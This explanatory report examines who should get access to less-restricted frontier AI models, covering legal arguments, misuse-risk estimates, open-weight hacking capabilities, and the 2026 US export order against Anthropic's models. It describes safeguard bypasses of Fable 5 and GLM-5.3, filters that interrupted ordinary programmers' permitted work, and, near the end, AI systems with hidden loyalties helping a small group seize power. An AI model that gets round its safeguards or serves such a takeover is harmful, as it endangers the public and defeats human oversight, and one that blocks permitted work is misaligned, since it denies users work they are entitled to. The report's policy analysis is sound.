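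The word "lawful" doesn't set a clear limit either. It is often legal to read about a poison or possess exploit code, and a crime only to use either against someone. A company that had to supply all lawful information would have to give the public much of what it now reserves for approved testers. What it could withhold would therefore depend mostly on Altman's exception for harm.

Private companies also have more freedom than governments to decline a request. A newspaper doesn't censor anyone by leaving out a recipe for explosives, and readers can go elsewhere. But the reasons for respecting adults' judgement still apply to companies, especially if a few of them come to answer most of people's questions. A company should have a good reason to withhold lawful information. It will rarely have one when the main risk is to the adult who asks or when the answer is in standard textbooks, but it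 has a much stronger reason when the answer would directly help someone hurt others.

### Free-speech groups and the "right to compute"

Several American organisations have made legal arguments of this kind. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) argues that AI outputs are expressive and so have the same constitutional protection as other speech. Its author, Corbin Barthold, adds that AI outputs are information and "the public has a constitutional right to receive them" (TechFreedom). The Future of Free Speech's *Comments to the Federal Trade Commission* also argues that users have a right to receive expression through new technology, and warns the agency against judging the ideology of a model's answers.

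All these arguments are about what governments may do. FIRE, a group that defends free expression, objects to laws that push developers to "suppress lawful outputs, restrict model capabilities, or deny access to information". It accepts that lawmakers can legitimately address fraud, discrimination and election interference. It also wants to protect developers' editorial judgement, and warns that without constitutional protection, officials could dictate what models produce. That reasoning would make it harder for a government to order Anthropic to remove its filters, because if the First Amendment protects a developer's choice of what its model will say, it presumably protects the choice to refuse as well.

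Free-speech arguments are stronger when a company refuses a request because of state pressure. The US export order, for example, contributed to the tighter filter that interrupted ordinary programmers using Fable 5. Courts can have a similar effect. The Free Speech Center reports that one tracker lists nearly 100 US liability cases against AI developers. It expects that broad liability for harmful advice would lead companies to restrict what their models say.

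Others think the Constitution leaves more room for regulation. In *AFPI Releases New Report on AI Chatbot Regulation and the First Amendment*, Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, argues that chatbots are interactive services, not "modern public squares", so lawmakers can require age checks, parental controls and transparency. These rules would limit children's access more than adults', though adults would also have to prove their age.

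"Right to compute" laws also restrain only governments, though they sound closer to a right to unfiltered AI. Montana's governor signed the first on 17 April 2025, according to the Journal of Cyber Policy's *Montana Governor Signs Right to Compute Act into Law* (2025). Under the Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025), restrictions on privately owning or using computing resources for lawful purposes must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored" to a compelling government interest. The act defines this as an interest of the highest order in protecting the public that the government can't achieve by less restrictive means. Its examples include preventing fraud and protecting people from harmful deepfakes.

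The act applies to state and local government in Montana and doesn't override federal law. It could help a resident who runs an open-weight model at home if the state tried to ban such models without a strong reason. It doesn't give that resident a claim against Anthropic for refusing a request, because Anthropic isn't a government.

Supporters describe the right in similar terms. The Mackinac Center, a Michigan think tank that wants its state to follow Montana, argues that lawful access to computing is "not a privilege to be granted by the government". ALEC, a group that drafts model bills for state legislators, bases the right on property as well as expression in its *Right to Compute Act*. Its sister organisation, ALEC Action, says in *Support for New Hampshire HB 1124, Relative to the Right to Compute* that the right would not excuse harmful conduct by AI companies or others.

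The New Hampshire bill didn't become law. A House committee backed it 15–0 and the House passed it in March 2026, but the Senate sent it for further study in May, according to the General Court's official record, *relative to the right to compute* (2026).

### What each claim would require

The four claims have quite different consequences for how companies release models. The table does not cover how much extra misuse each policy might cause.

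| Claim | Open weights | Public services | Trusted access programmes | Internal models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same rules for everyone | Release a model's weights to everyone or to nobody | Apply the same refusals to every customer | Close them, or give everyone the same access | Give staff the public version, even for testing, or give the public the staff version |
| A fair chance to qualify | No duty to release weights, but open criteria for choosing any early partners | Tell people whose requests a filter blocks how to apply | Publish the criteria, accept several kinds of proof and hear appeals | Let outsiders apply for similar work under similar conditions |
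| Enough for legitimate needs | Release weights where hosted models can't meet an important need and the risk is acceptable | Keep mistaken refusals rare and prices affordable | Decide urgent cases quickly and help those with no alternative first | No duty to share them if outsiders can meet their needs in other ways |
| An adult's freedom to seek lawful information | Governments need a strong reason to stop people using them lawfully | Answer adults' lawful questions unless the answer would directly help someone harm others | Require proof of a profession only for help that could seriously harm others | No general right to use them |

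## How much misuse risk would wider access add?

Wider access to a less filtered model adds little risk when attackers can already download an equally capable one, and much more when they can't. In hacking, open-weight models reached the level of Anthropic's restricted Mythos models within about five months in 2026, so filtering any one model gave only temporary protection. In biology, there is less evidence and the worst outcomes are far more severe, which gives companies a better reason to be strict.

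### Expected harm per user

A company considering whether to lift safeguards for a group can compare the benefit per user with the expected harm per user. Lifting the safeguards is worthwhile if the benefit is larger. The expected harm is m × d × H, where m is the share of users who are malicious, d is the added chance that a malicious user causes the harm, and H is the size of that harm.

The numbers in this example are invented because the true values are very uncertain. Suppose one user in 100,000 is malicious, access raises that person's chance of causing a disaster by 1 percentage point, and the disaster would cost $10 billion. The expected harm is then $1,000 per user. A million users would include about ten malicious ones, who together would add roughly a 10% chance of a disaster. A professional penetration tester might gain more than $1,000 from the access, but someone who is merely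 curious probably wouldn't.

| Situation | Malicious users (m) | Added chance of harm (d) | Expected harm per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open to everyone, no comparable alternative | 1 in 100,000 | 1% | $1,000 |
| Open only to vetted users | 1 in 10 million | 1% | $10 |
| Open to everyone, but attackers already have an equally capable unprotected model | 1 in 100,000 | 0.01% | $10 |
| Vetted users, and the same alternative exists | 1 in 10 million | 0.01% | 10 cents |

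In this example, vetting reduces the expected harm a hundredfold by keeping malicious people out. The availability of an alternative reduces it by the same factor, because malicious people who do get access gain little they didn't already have.

The risk that wider access adds through common crimes can be small when averaged over all users. If one user in 1,000 were a fraudster, access raised each fraudster's chance of success by 10 percentage points, and a successful fraud cost $10,000, the added expected harm would be $1 per user. Strict refusals are therefore easiest to defend where a single crime could do enormous damage.

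### What the formula leaves out

A 1% chance of losing $10 billion has the same expected cost as a one-in-a-million chance of losing $100 trillion, roughly what the world economy produces in a year. A country could recover from the first loss, but perhaps nobody could recover from the second. People who care about avoiding irreversible disasters will want a larger margin than the expected-cost formula gives.

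Rare disasters are also the hardest to estimate. Suppose an analyst is 90% confident that d is only 0.01% but thinks there is a 10% chance that it is 1%. With the other numbers unchanged, the expected harm is $109 per user, and $100 of that comes from the 1% case. Two careful people could agree about almost everything and still reach opposite conclusions because one of them thinks that case is slightly more likely.

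The formula also doesn't account for who gains and who loses. A user who gains $1,500 from access that imposes $1,000 of expected harm on strangers comes out ahead, and so does the company that sells the subscription. The strangers didn't agree to this and may get nothing from it. Sometimes they benefit too, for example when an approved tester repairs software they use, and a fair calculation would include that.

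Finally, m and d can depend on each other. Someone who fools an identity check and invents a convincing security job is probably more competent than the average criminal. If vetting cuts the number of malicious users a hundredfold but those who remain are five times as likely to succeed, the expected harm is $50 per user, instead of the $10 it would be if their chance of success were unchanged.

### Beginners in a laboratory

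The best direct evidence on d in biology comes from a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The trial recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. All could use the internet, and half could also use the leading mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off. Because the groups differed only in access to AI, the difference between their results measures marginal risk, meaning the harm a model adds to what people could already do.

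The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to complete tasks that model how someone would build a virus from its genetic sequence. They grew cells, assembled DNA and tried to produce a type of virus used in gene therapy. They got safety training but no instructions for the tasks, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. The AI group did better on some intermediate work. For instance, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the others, and they did so about six days sooner. They were also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. But the models often supplied wrong DNA sequences and reagents, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

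This is fairly good evidence that the models of 2025 didn't give beginners the skills of virologists. It is weaker evidence that they made no difference, because only nine people finished. Pooling the results of all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied the chance of completing the core work by 1.32, with a plausible range from 0.69 to 2.35. That would raise the control group's 6.6% success rate to about 9%, though anything from 5% to 16% is plausible. Even a person who succeeded would be a long way from causing an epidemic.

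Two things could make d larger today. The models in the trial are more than a year old, and Anthropic's newer ones are much better at real scientific work. Skilled users may also gain more than beginners. Most of the biologists in Anthropic's crop-protection exercise thought they had needed the model, although no laboratory trial with a control group tested this.

Some of this help is already available without strict filters. SaferAI found that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 refused none of the dual-use biology tasks it was given, according to The Next Web. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models did. Neither result establishes that the answers would work in a laboratory, so we can't tell from them how far the alternative reduces d.

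### Attackers who let the model do the work

A beginner who wants to make a biological virus has to handle cells and equipment, whereas a hacker can leave much of the work to a model. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested this for the research group Epoch AI in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, using GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2. Mozilla sometimes publishes a security fix for its Firefox browser before the update reaches users. GLM-5.3 worked out which flaws such fixes repaired and built attacks on six recent Firefox releases for about $1,000 each. The victim only had to load a web page, and the attacker could then read files and steal saved passwords.

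*Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that in UK AISI's December comparison, Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the whole attack on a small simulated network in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. Each successful attack with Kimi cost about $42. Kimi didn't refuse any task, so the testers didn't need a jailbreak. Ten attempts are too few to show which model is better, and the networks had no human defenders, so the results may not carry over to a well-run bank.

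There is also some evidence of criminal use. In late September and early October 2026, someone broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions within days. Citing public reports, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) says the attacker used a Chinese open-source tool for penetration testing, running on a model from DeepSeek. If so, at least one serious attacker chose an open model. We can't tell how much the model added, because we don't know whether the attacker would have succeeded with older tools.

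### How far behind are open-weight models?

The value of d for a hosted model depends on how good the best open alternative is. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects several estimates of how far open models are behind the frontier, including Barry's in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The UK's AISI published its own estimate in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) calculated the most recent one.

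| Date | Source | Ability | Time behind proprietary models |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | Overall | About 3 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | Overall | 4 months |
| July 2026 | AISI | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| October 2026 | Barry | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| December 2026 | Raschka | Overall | About 3 months |

Raschka measured how far open-weight models lag behind proprietary ones by taking the score of the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, and finding the first publicly available proprietary model to reach it, Fable 5.1. Fable 5.1 had reached that score 64 days before Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November. By 3 December the lag was 93 days, although neither model had changed, because it grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. Two estimates made a month apart can therefore differ a lot without any change in whether open models are catching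 up.

The calculation leaves out models that companies keep for themselves or for approved partners. Defenders with early access and the companies' own staff may therefore have a head start of more than three months.

A model's overall ability is also a poor guide to its hacking ability. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind on the overall index when it came out in July. But it scored 32.2% in the joint British and American hacking assessment, while the top American models averaged 76.2%, according to *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). An estimate of d for hacking should therefore use the hacking figures.

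How far GLM-5.2 trails the best proprietary models depends on the test. On short tasks that each need one skill, AISI found that it did about as well as the best proprietary models released four months earlier. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. AISI treats the longer attacks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them.

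UK AISI measured a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so hacking tools seem to have spread faster in 2026. By December, it thought the shorter gap had broadly held. Even with a steady gap, the models attackers can download keep getting better. Martin reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open-weight models will probably match today's best proprietary ones during 2027.

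### Does one strict company make any difference?

Attackers can use whichever capable model is easiest to misuse, so companies' safeguards may together protect only as well as the weakest of them. Suppose an attacker would succeed 10% of the time with an unfiltered Mythos and 8% of the time with the best open model. Lifting Mythos's safeguards would then raise the attacker's chance of success by 2 percentage points, from 8% to 10%. Once attackers could also succeed 10% of the time with an open model, strict filters on Mythos would mostly inconvenience honest users.

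Uren (2026) made this kind of argument in June in the newsletter *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*. That same week, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, issued a warning. Uren interprets the warning to mean that the agencies no longer think anyone can keep powerful hacking abilities from people who would misuse them.

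That was probably premature in June. GLM-5.2, then the strongest open model for hacking, matched proprietary models that predated the large improvement Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. The argument became much stronger in August, when Z.ai released GLM-5.3. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) concluded in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, could build complete attacks by itself. They got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts with simple techniques. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but the American and British tests of open models support similar conclusions.

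Open models are also cheap to run. At the developers' advertised prices, a long simulated attack cost AISI about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and would have cost about $46 with GLM-5.2. An attacker who needs several tries may therefore prefer a slightly weaker but cheaper model.

There are two good replies to the weakest-link argument. The first is that the newest proprietary models remain ahead. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the British institute's hardest simulated network, while Kimi K3.1 Pro and Mythos 5 both failed. Removing Astra's safeguards would give attackers capabilities they can't get from a model they can download, but removing those of a year-old model might give them almost nothing new. It therefore makes sense to restrict new models most and loosen the restrictions as downloadable models catch up. OpenAI's security programme already works a little like this, since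 its lower tier reduces refusals on older models but not on the newest.

The second reply is that a delay can be valuable. Fasano and colleagues say that Anthropic's partners used their months of restricted access to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had a comparable model. An attacker who got such a model in September would have found fewer easy targets, provided someone had fixed the flaws by then.

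That condition matters because, after finding a flaw, developers have to write a fix and check that it doesn't break anything, and then millions of users have to install it. The Firefox experiment shows that publishing a fix can even help attackers by revealing where the flaw was. If AI helps defenders publish ten times as many fixes but users install them no faster, attackers with an open model will have ten times as many fixes to learn from. Organisations that update quickly benefit most from a few months of delay.

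The weakest-link argument also has a flaw when every developer uses it. Suppose two companies are each about to release an equally dangerous model. Each can say that its release adds no risk because the other model will be available anyway. Both might be right, yet together the releases would give attackers an ability they didn't have before. Judging a release by its marginal risk works well only when the alternative is already public, rather than just predicted.

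### Differential access

If dangerous abilities will spread eventually, the aim can be to ensure that defenders get them first and use them better. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, calls this differential access, which means shaping who can use AI with advanced hacking skills to give defenders an advantage over attackers. The paper sets out three approaches, with stricter ones for more dangerous models.

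- "Promote access" suits lower-risk abilities. The developer makes the model widely available, possibly as open weights, and may pay or help defenders to adopt it.
- "Manage access" suits medium-risk abilities. The developer checks who its customers are, controls which functions each can use, and gives priority to defenders whose work protects others, such as software suppliers.
- "Deny by default" suits the highest-risk abilities, such as those that would otherwise take a national intelligence agency. Only a few defenders get access, under close supervision.

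To choose between these approaches, a developer assesses the model's abilities and decides what it wants to protect. It then considers how critical each group of defenders is and how safely that group could use the model. The same model can call for different approaches. For example, a bank that maintains payment software might get managed access to a model that the developer denies to a small shop.

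The paper warns that withholding a model from defenders carries its own risk, because attackers might still steal a model, build one or use an open one that is nearly as good. The paper calls the resulting weakness an "offensive overhang". A company that looks only at m × d × H and ignores the benefit will refuse too much.

Current programmes resemble several of the paper's proposals. One would give a small group of key defenders early access to find and repair flaws, much as Anthropic's Project Glasswing did. Another would give many independent researchers monitored access to dual-use functions, as the lower tiers at Anthropic and OpenAI partly do. A third would let the owner of a very capable model use it to test other organisations' defences without giving them access to it. Those organisations would learn where they are vulnerable but couldn't use the model to attack anyone else.

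The strictest form of "deny by default" gives access only to developers and governments. Anthropic moved partly in this direction on 8 December 2026, when, according to Martin, it said it would block all customers from using Claude to break encryption. Vetting customers doesn't help much if even an honest customer's discovery could expose a system that everyone depends on.

### Defenders who can't use what they get

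Ee and Kraprayoon (2026), who worked on the 2025 paper, argue in *Beyond Glasswing* that companies have adopted only half of differential access. They agree that restricting a model can gain useful time, but object that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has a concrete plan for using access to better protect the organisations that need it most.

Glasswing's first partners included Apple, the security company CrowdStrike and the Linux Foundation, all of which have expert staff. Hospitals, water utilities and port authorities often run old systems with small security teams, and can't match a bank's salaries. Until now, many of them have been fairly safe because skilled attackers were scarce and had better targets. They lose that protection if a $42 run can do a skilled attacker's work.

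A hospital that gets approval for Mythos but has nobody to run it gains almost nothing. Ee and Kraprayoon therefore want governments to do three things while the head start lasts:

- decide which defenders to help first, starting with energy, water, transport and communications, and with software that many sectors share
- turn models into tools that fit a particular workplace, and test them on copies of its systems
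- send engineers to install the tools in organisations that can't hire their own.

An American government health research programme is spending more than $40 million on tools to find and repair flaws in hospital systems. Businesses may not provide similar tools for small utilities on their own, because these utilities are a fragmented market with little money.

Ee and Kraprayoon also acknowledge that restricted access delays useful products, makes it harder for outsiders to check a company's claims about its model, and divides organisations into those with the best AI and those without. They argue that even a modest rise in cybercrime would cost far more than the help they propose, but they don't give a budget. Their proposal is still a useful correction to the way companies describe success, because the number of flaws that approved organisations repair matters more than how many organisations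 are approved.

A head start may help less against biological threats than against software attacks. A software company can send out a repair within days, but a new vaccine has to be tested and manufactured before it protects anyone. A six-month head start would help most if governments used it to strengthen disease monitoring and prepare to make vaccines, and restricting a model doesn't ensure that they will.

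### Proposals to restrict open-weight models

Safeguards on hosted models matter less as open models improve, so some politicians want to deal with the open models directly. On 20 November 2026, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairmen of two US House committees, published a joint report on Chinese models. They announced it in the House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026). Their staff had spent seven months examining the use of these models by American businesses, including the rental platform Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor.

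The chairmen compare Chinese models to network equipment from Huawei and ZTE. American carriers bought that equipment because it was cheap, and Congress later provided $5 billion to remove it. According to Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, the chairmen want to bar the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure and to build up American open models. They also recommend finding out which models organisations are running, sharing information on threats, and punishing companies that copy American models without permission.

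The report contains arguments about both misuse and dependence on China. The House Homeland Security Committee says anyone can strip the safeguards from GLM-5.3 for a few thousand dollars of computing, and that it is no longer safe to assume Chinese models are six months behind in cybersecurity. The main restrictions apply to American organisations that use the models for things like customer service. They might protect those organisations from hidden faults or a sudden price rise, but they would do very little about misuse, because criminals could still download GLM-5.3 without a federal contract.

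A stricter rule could address misuse directly by stopping developers from publishing the weights of models above a certain level of danger. But a country can enforce it only on developers within its reach. If the United States applied it alone, American open models would disappear and the Chinese ones that attackers already prefer would remain. Defenders who need to run a model on their own machines, as Hugging Face did after its break-in, would then depend even more on Chinese developers.

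Businesses also have ordinary reasons to use these models. The chairmen themselves found that companies choose them for their price, performance and the freedom to adapt them, and that the United States has no competitive alternative. Amazon published the weights of a model called Ergo eleven days later, but Raschka puts it about six months behind the best proprietary models, twice as far behind as Kimi K3.1 Pro, so a company that had to switch to it would lose some quality.

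Congress has also considered a milder bill, which would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones but leave companies free to choose (The Star, *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race*, September 2026). Better American models could reduce dependence on China. But a capable open model can help attackers wherever it comes from, so the bill would reduce misuse only if the American models' safeguards were harder to remove.

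Developers can also slow down voluntarily. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages, delaying the weights by two weeks to strengthen the safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary delay with the lasting registration requirements at OpenAI and Anthropic, and suggests that the release gave both sides of the debate some support. Z.ai had taken the danger seriously enough to wait. But two weeks is short compared with the months that Glasswing's partners had, and Anthropic's later tests suggest that the safeguards still weren't hard to bypass after the extra work.

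China could lengthen the gap for its own reasons by restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. The House Homeland Security Committee mentions reports that Beijing has considered this. Such a restriction would limit what attackers, small hospitals and independent researchers outside China could download next year, but copies of GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro that people have already downloaded would keep working.

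## Who should decide who gets fewer safeguards?

People who agree that some users should have a less restricted model may still disagree about who should choose those users. In 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and US officials made most of these choices, often without explaining them to the people they left out. Companies know their own models best and governments know more about foreign threats, so it is reasonable for both to take part. But wrongly rejected applicants generally could not appeal to anyone independent.

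### How Anthropic chose its first partners

Anthropic first shared Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, which began in April 2026 with 11 other named organisations, including Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and the bank JPMorganChase. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software, and later put the number of initial partners at roughly 50.

On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations based in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, bringing the total to around 200. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company wanted industries mostly missing from the first group, such as power, water and healthcare, and suppliers whose code many other organisations rely on. It chose partners on whom a successful attack could be catastrophic, and estimated that for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million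 people. New partners had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access.

This was a sensible way to protect many people through a few organisations, but it relied heavily on Anthropic's judgement. The company's announcement named none of the 150 new partners and gave no estimates for individual organisations. Amazon, a launch partner, was also an investor in Anthropic. Its cloud business would easily qualify on its merits, but outsiders can't check whether Anthropic applied the same standard to less obvious candidates.

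Choosing partners by hand also can't meet the expected need. Anthropic thinks hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers will probably need the most advanced security tools. Even if only 100,000 did, Glasswing would have reached about one in 500 of them.

### Were poorer countries left out?

Most poorer countries probably got no direct access. TechCrunch's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* repeats a list that the Financial Times obtained from someone familiar with the expansion: Australia, Canada, New Zealand, Japan, South Korea, India and eight countries in western Europe. India is the only country on the list that isn't rich, and only a few undisclosed organisations there got access, according to Free Press Journal's *Few Indian Entities Get Access To Anthropic's Mythos AI Model*.

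No African or Latin American country appears on the list, but the list has only 14 countries and Anthropic counted more than 15, so at least one is missing even if Anthropic's count includes the United States. The available evidence suggests that Anthropic chose mainly rich countries friendly to the United States, though it did not exclude every poorer country, since India is on the list.

Anthropic's focus on the largest possible harm may have contributed. Most countries have fewer than 100 million people, so an attack on a water company serving only one of them couldn't affect that many, however badly it hurt the country. An attack on a German software supplier with customers on every continent could easily affect more than 100 million people.

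Poorer countries benefit when Glasswing's partners repair software used around the world, and Anthropic says most of the new partners provide critical infrastructure to many other countries. But those repairs don't fix software that a government's own programmers wrote, such as a tax system. Somebody has to examine that code, and the government may have no approved organisation to ask.

### The order of 12 June

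Ten days after the expansion, the US government overruled Anthropic's decisions on who could use its newest models. Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the administration about this, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was the first there to hear of it, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026). Five other companies reportedly raised concerns too (The Decoder's *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown*).

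On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick phoned Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on President Trump's instructions. A letter from Lutnick arrived at 5:21 that afternoon. It barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national, in the United States or abroad, access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5 without a licence, including Anthropic's own foreign employees.

Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it turned both models off for everyone that night. A US official told Axios that Amodei called back after realising the models would have to go offline, and that Lutnick replied that this was the goal. If that account is accurate, the government used a rule about foreigners to get a complete shutdown.

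The legal tool was an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department tell a single company, without public consultation, that it now needs an export licence. Law professor Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, describes this as the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model and considers the legal basis plausible but unclear.

The main doubt is whether using a model counts as exporting it. Export law can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as exporting it to that person's country. But Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a Fable user receives only answers and never sees the parameters. The government might reply that a rival could collect enough answers to train a copy. But the same rules don't count sharing a compiled program with a foreigner as this kind of export, even though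 a skilled person can sometimes reconstruct its source code. The company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June.

On 26 June, Lutnick waived the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (Fatimah, 2026) reported that more than 100 companies and institutions were to regain access. The waiver didn't mention Fable 5, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). So for a few days, approved organisations could use Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, while nobody could use the heavily filtered Fable 5. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

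### Was the danger serious enough?

David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, gave the fullest public account of the government's reasons. He said a credible partner of both Anthropic and the government had shown a bypass that made a "cyber weapon" usable. He also said officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and the company refused. If Anthropic had refused to fix a flaw that serious, most people would want a public authority to be able to step in.

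Anthropic disputed how serious the technique was. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company said that the letter gave no specific details and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. By its account, the technique was to ask Fable to read some code and fix the flaws, which revealed a few minor, known vulnerabilities. Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to every company would stop essentially all new releases of leading models.

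Outside security experts mostly agreed with Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, who founded the security company Luta Security and has advised the US government, reviewed Amazon's findings at Anthropic's request. She concluded that the bypass needed only the words "Fix this code" (Fortune, 2026), and told Axios that all AI models need to be able to help defenders in this way (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, organised an open letter against the restrictions that nearly 150 security leaders signed (Axios, *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*, 2026). Many defenders wanted the model back, so they weren't neutral. But Amazon is an investor in Anthropic, so it had little commercial reason to exaggerate the problem.

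The accounts of the repair also differ. A US official told Axios that CAISI and the National Security Agency (NSA) found Anthropic's first changes inadequate and demanded more. Anthropic reported that CAISI thought highly of both versions. Both accounts could be true, since a filter can stop nearly every attack and still miss the one that worries officials. Without the test results, the public can't tell whether the extra work made anyone safer.

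The bypass was real, but the public evidence doesn't justify withdrawing Fable for everyone while GPT-5.5, which could find the same flaws, stayed on sale. This unequal treatment also made people question the government's motives. Earlier in 2026, the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after a dispute over the use of AI for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the company had sued. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order. None of this proves retaliation, but if the government had published a standard beforehand, it could have shown that it was treating Anthropic like any other company.

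The order also had few internal checks. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that other agencies hadn't formally reviewed the order and that the law didn't require them to (S&P Global (2026)). So one department could shut off a product that, according to Anthropic, had reached hundreds of millions of people.

### Nationality as a test of trust

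The June order barred everyone except US citizens and lawful residents from using Fable 5, regardless of their record or work. An American extortionist could legally have kept using the model, while a Canadian hospital's security team could not. Rozenshtein warned that restrictions on Anthropic's foreign staff might exclude some of the researchers needed to repair the safeguards.

Nationality is somewhat relevant. A government can reasonably fear that another country's intelligence service will use a model to attack it, and companies can't investigate that risk well by themselves. One regulation that Lutnick cited concerns military intelligence in particular countries, including Russia and China. But the order applied to citizens of every foreign country, including close allies. It also wouldn't reliably stop a spy, who could borrow or buy an American's account.

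Companies would find such a rule hard to follow even if they asked every user for a passport. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warns in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that many businesses build AI models into their own software. A German engineer at an American car maker might use a programming tool without knowing that it sends requests to Fable. The car maker would have to trace every such connection and work out who benefits from it.

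Lutnick's letter of 26 June made access depend on whether the government had approved a person's organisation, instead of on their nationality. A French analyst at an approved American bank could use Mythos 5 again, because the government trusted the bank to supervise its staff. This is a better test, since an employer knows what its staff do and the government can hold it responsible. But The State of AI's *US clears Anthropic to bring back Mythos 5* reports that Lutnick kept the power to change the list of approved organisations at any time, so approval was easy to withdraw.

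### The executive order of 2 June

Ten days before the export controls, Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), an order that gave officials 60 days to design a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities. The NSA director then decides, after consulting other officials, which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

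Under the order, developers of those models can voluntarily give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners, whom the developer and the government choose together. The order also tells officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. Companies might otherwise overlook such organisations, which is a good reason to involve a government.

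The order explicitly doesn't authorise compulsory licensing of new models. It also creates no right enforceable in court against the government, so an organisation that officials leave off a list couldn't sue under the order.

OpenAI's release of GPT-5.6 later that month showed how informal the process could be. At first, OpenAI offered the model only to around 20 government-approved companies (Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026)). OpenAI executives said they sent officials a list of customers and got feedback, but couldn't explain how the White House decided (WIRED's *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them*). When the limits ended in July, a White House official denied that the administration had given clearance, saying OpenAI didn't need it (Axios' *Scoop* (2026)). A company left off the list therefore had nobody to appeal to, because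 OpenAI was following the government's wishes and the government denied having made a decision.

Someone familiar with the June events described the result to Axios as a "de-facto licensing regime". That description seems fair for those weeks, because a company has little freedom to refuse a voluntary scheme when the government has just shown that it can take a competitor's model off the market.

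*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, by the British defence think tank RUSI, compares the American order with European law. The EU's AI Act also lets officials demand information about general-purpose models and test them, but a public law sets out those powers. RUSI accepts that governments have good reasons to examine models, but objects that the American threshold is secret, so companies and foreign governments can't tell whether officials apply it consistently.

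### When only a few people have the strongest models

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) argues that if only a company's executives or a president's closest advisers had a model that never refuses, they could eventually use advanced AI to seize control of a country, even an established democracy. People who seize power today need the cooperation of soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse. AI systems that do those jobs might obey one person.

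Forethought, a research organisation, identifies three dangers. Developers or governments could build AI systems that openly obey one leader, someone could give a system a hidden loyalty, or a small group could gain exclusive access to abilities that help it take power. Exclusive access could develop gradually:

1. Rising costs leave fewer companies able to build the best models. One of them may pull far ahead once AI does most of its research.
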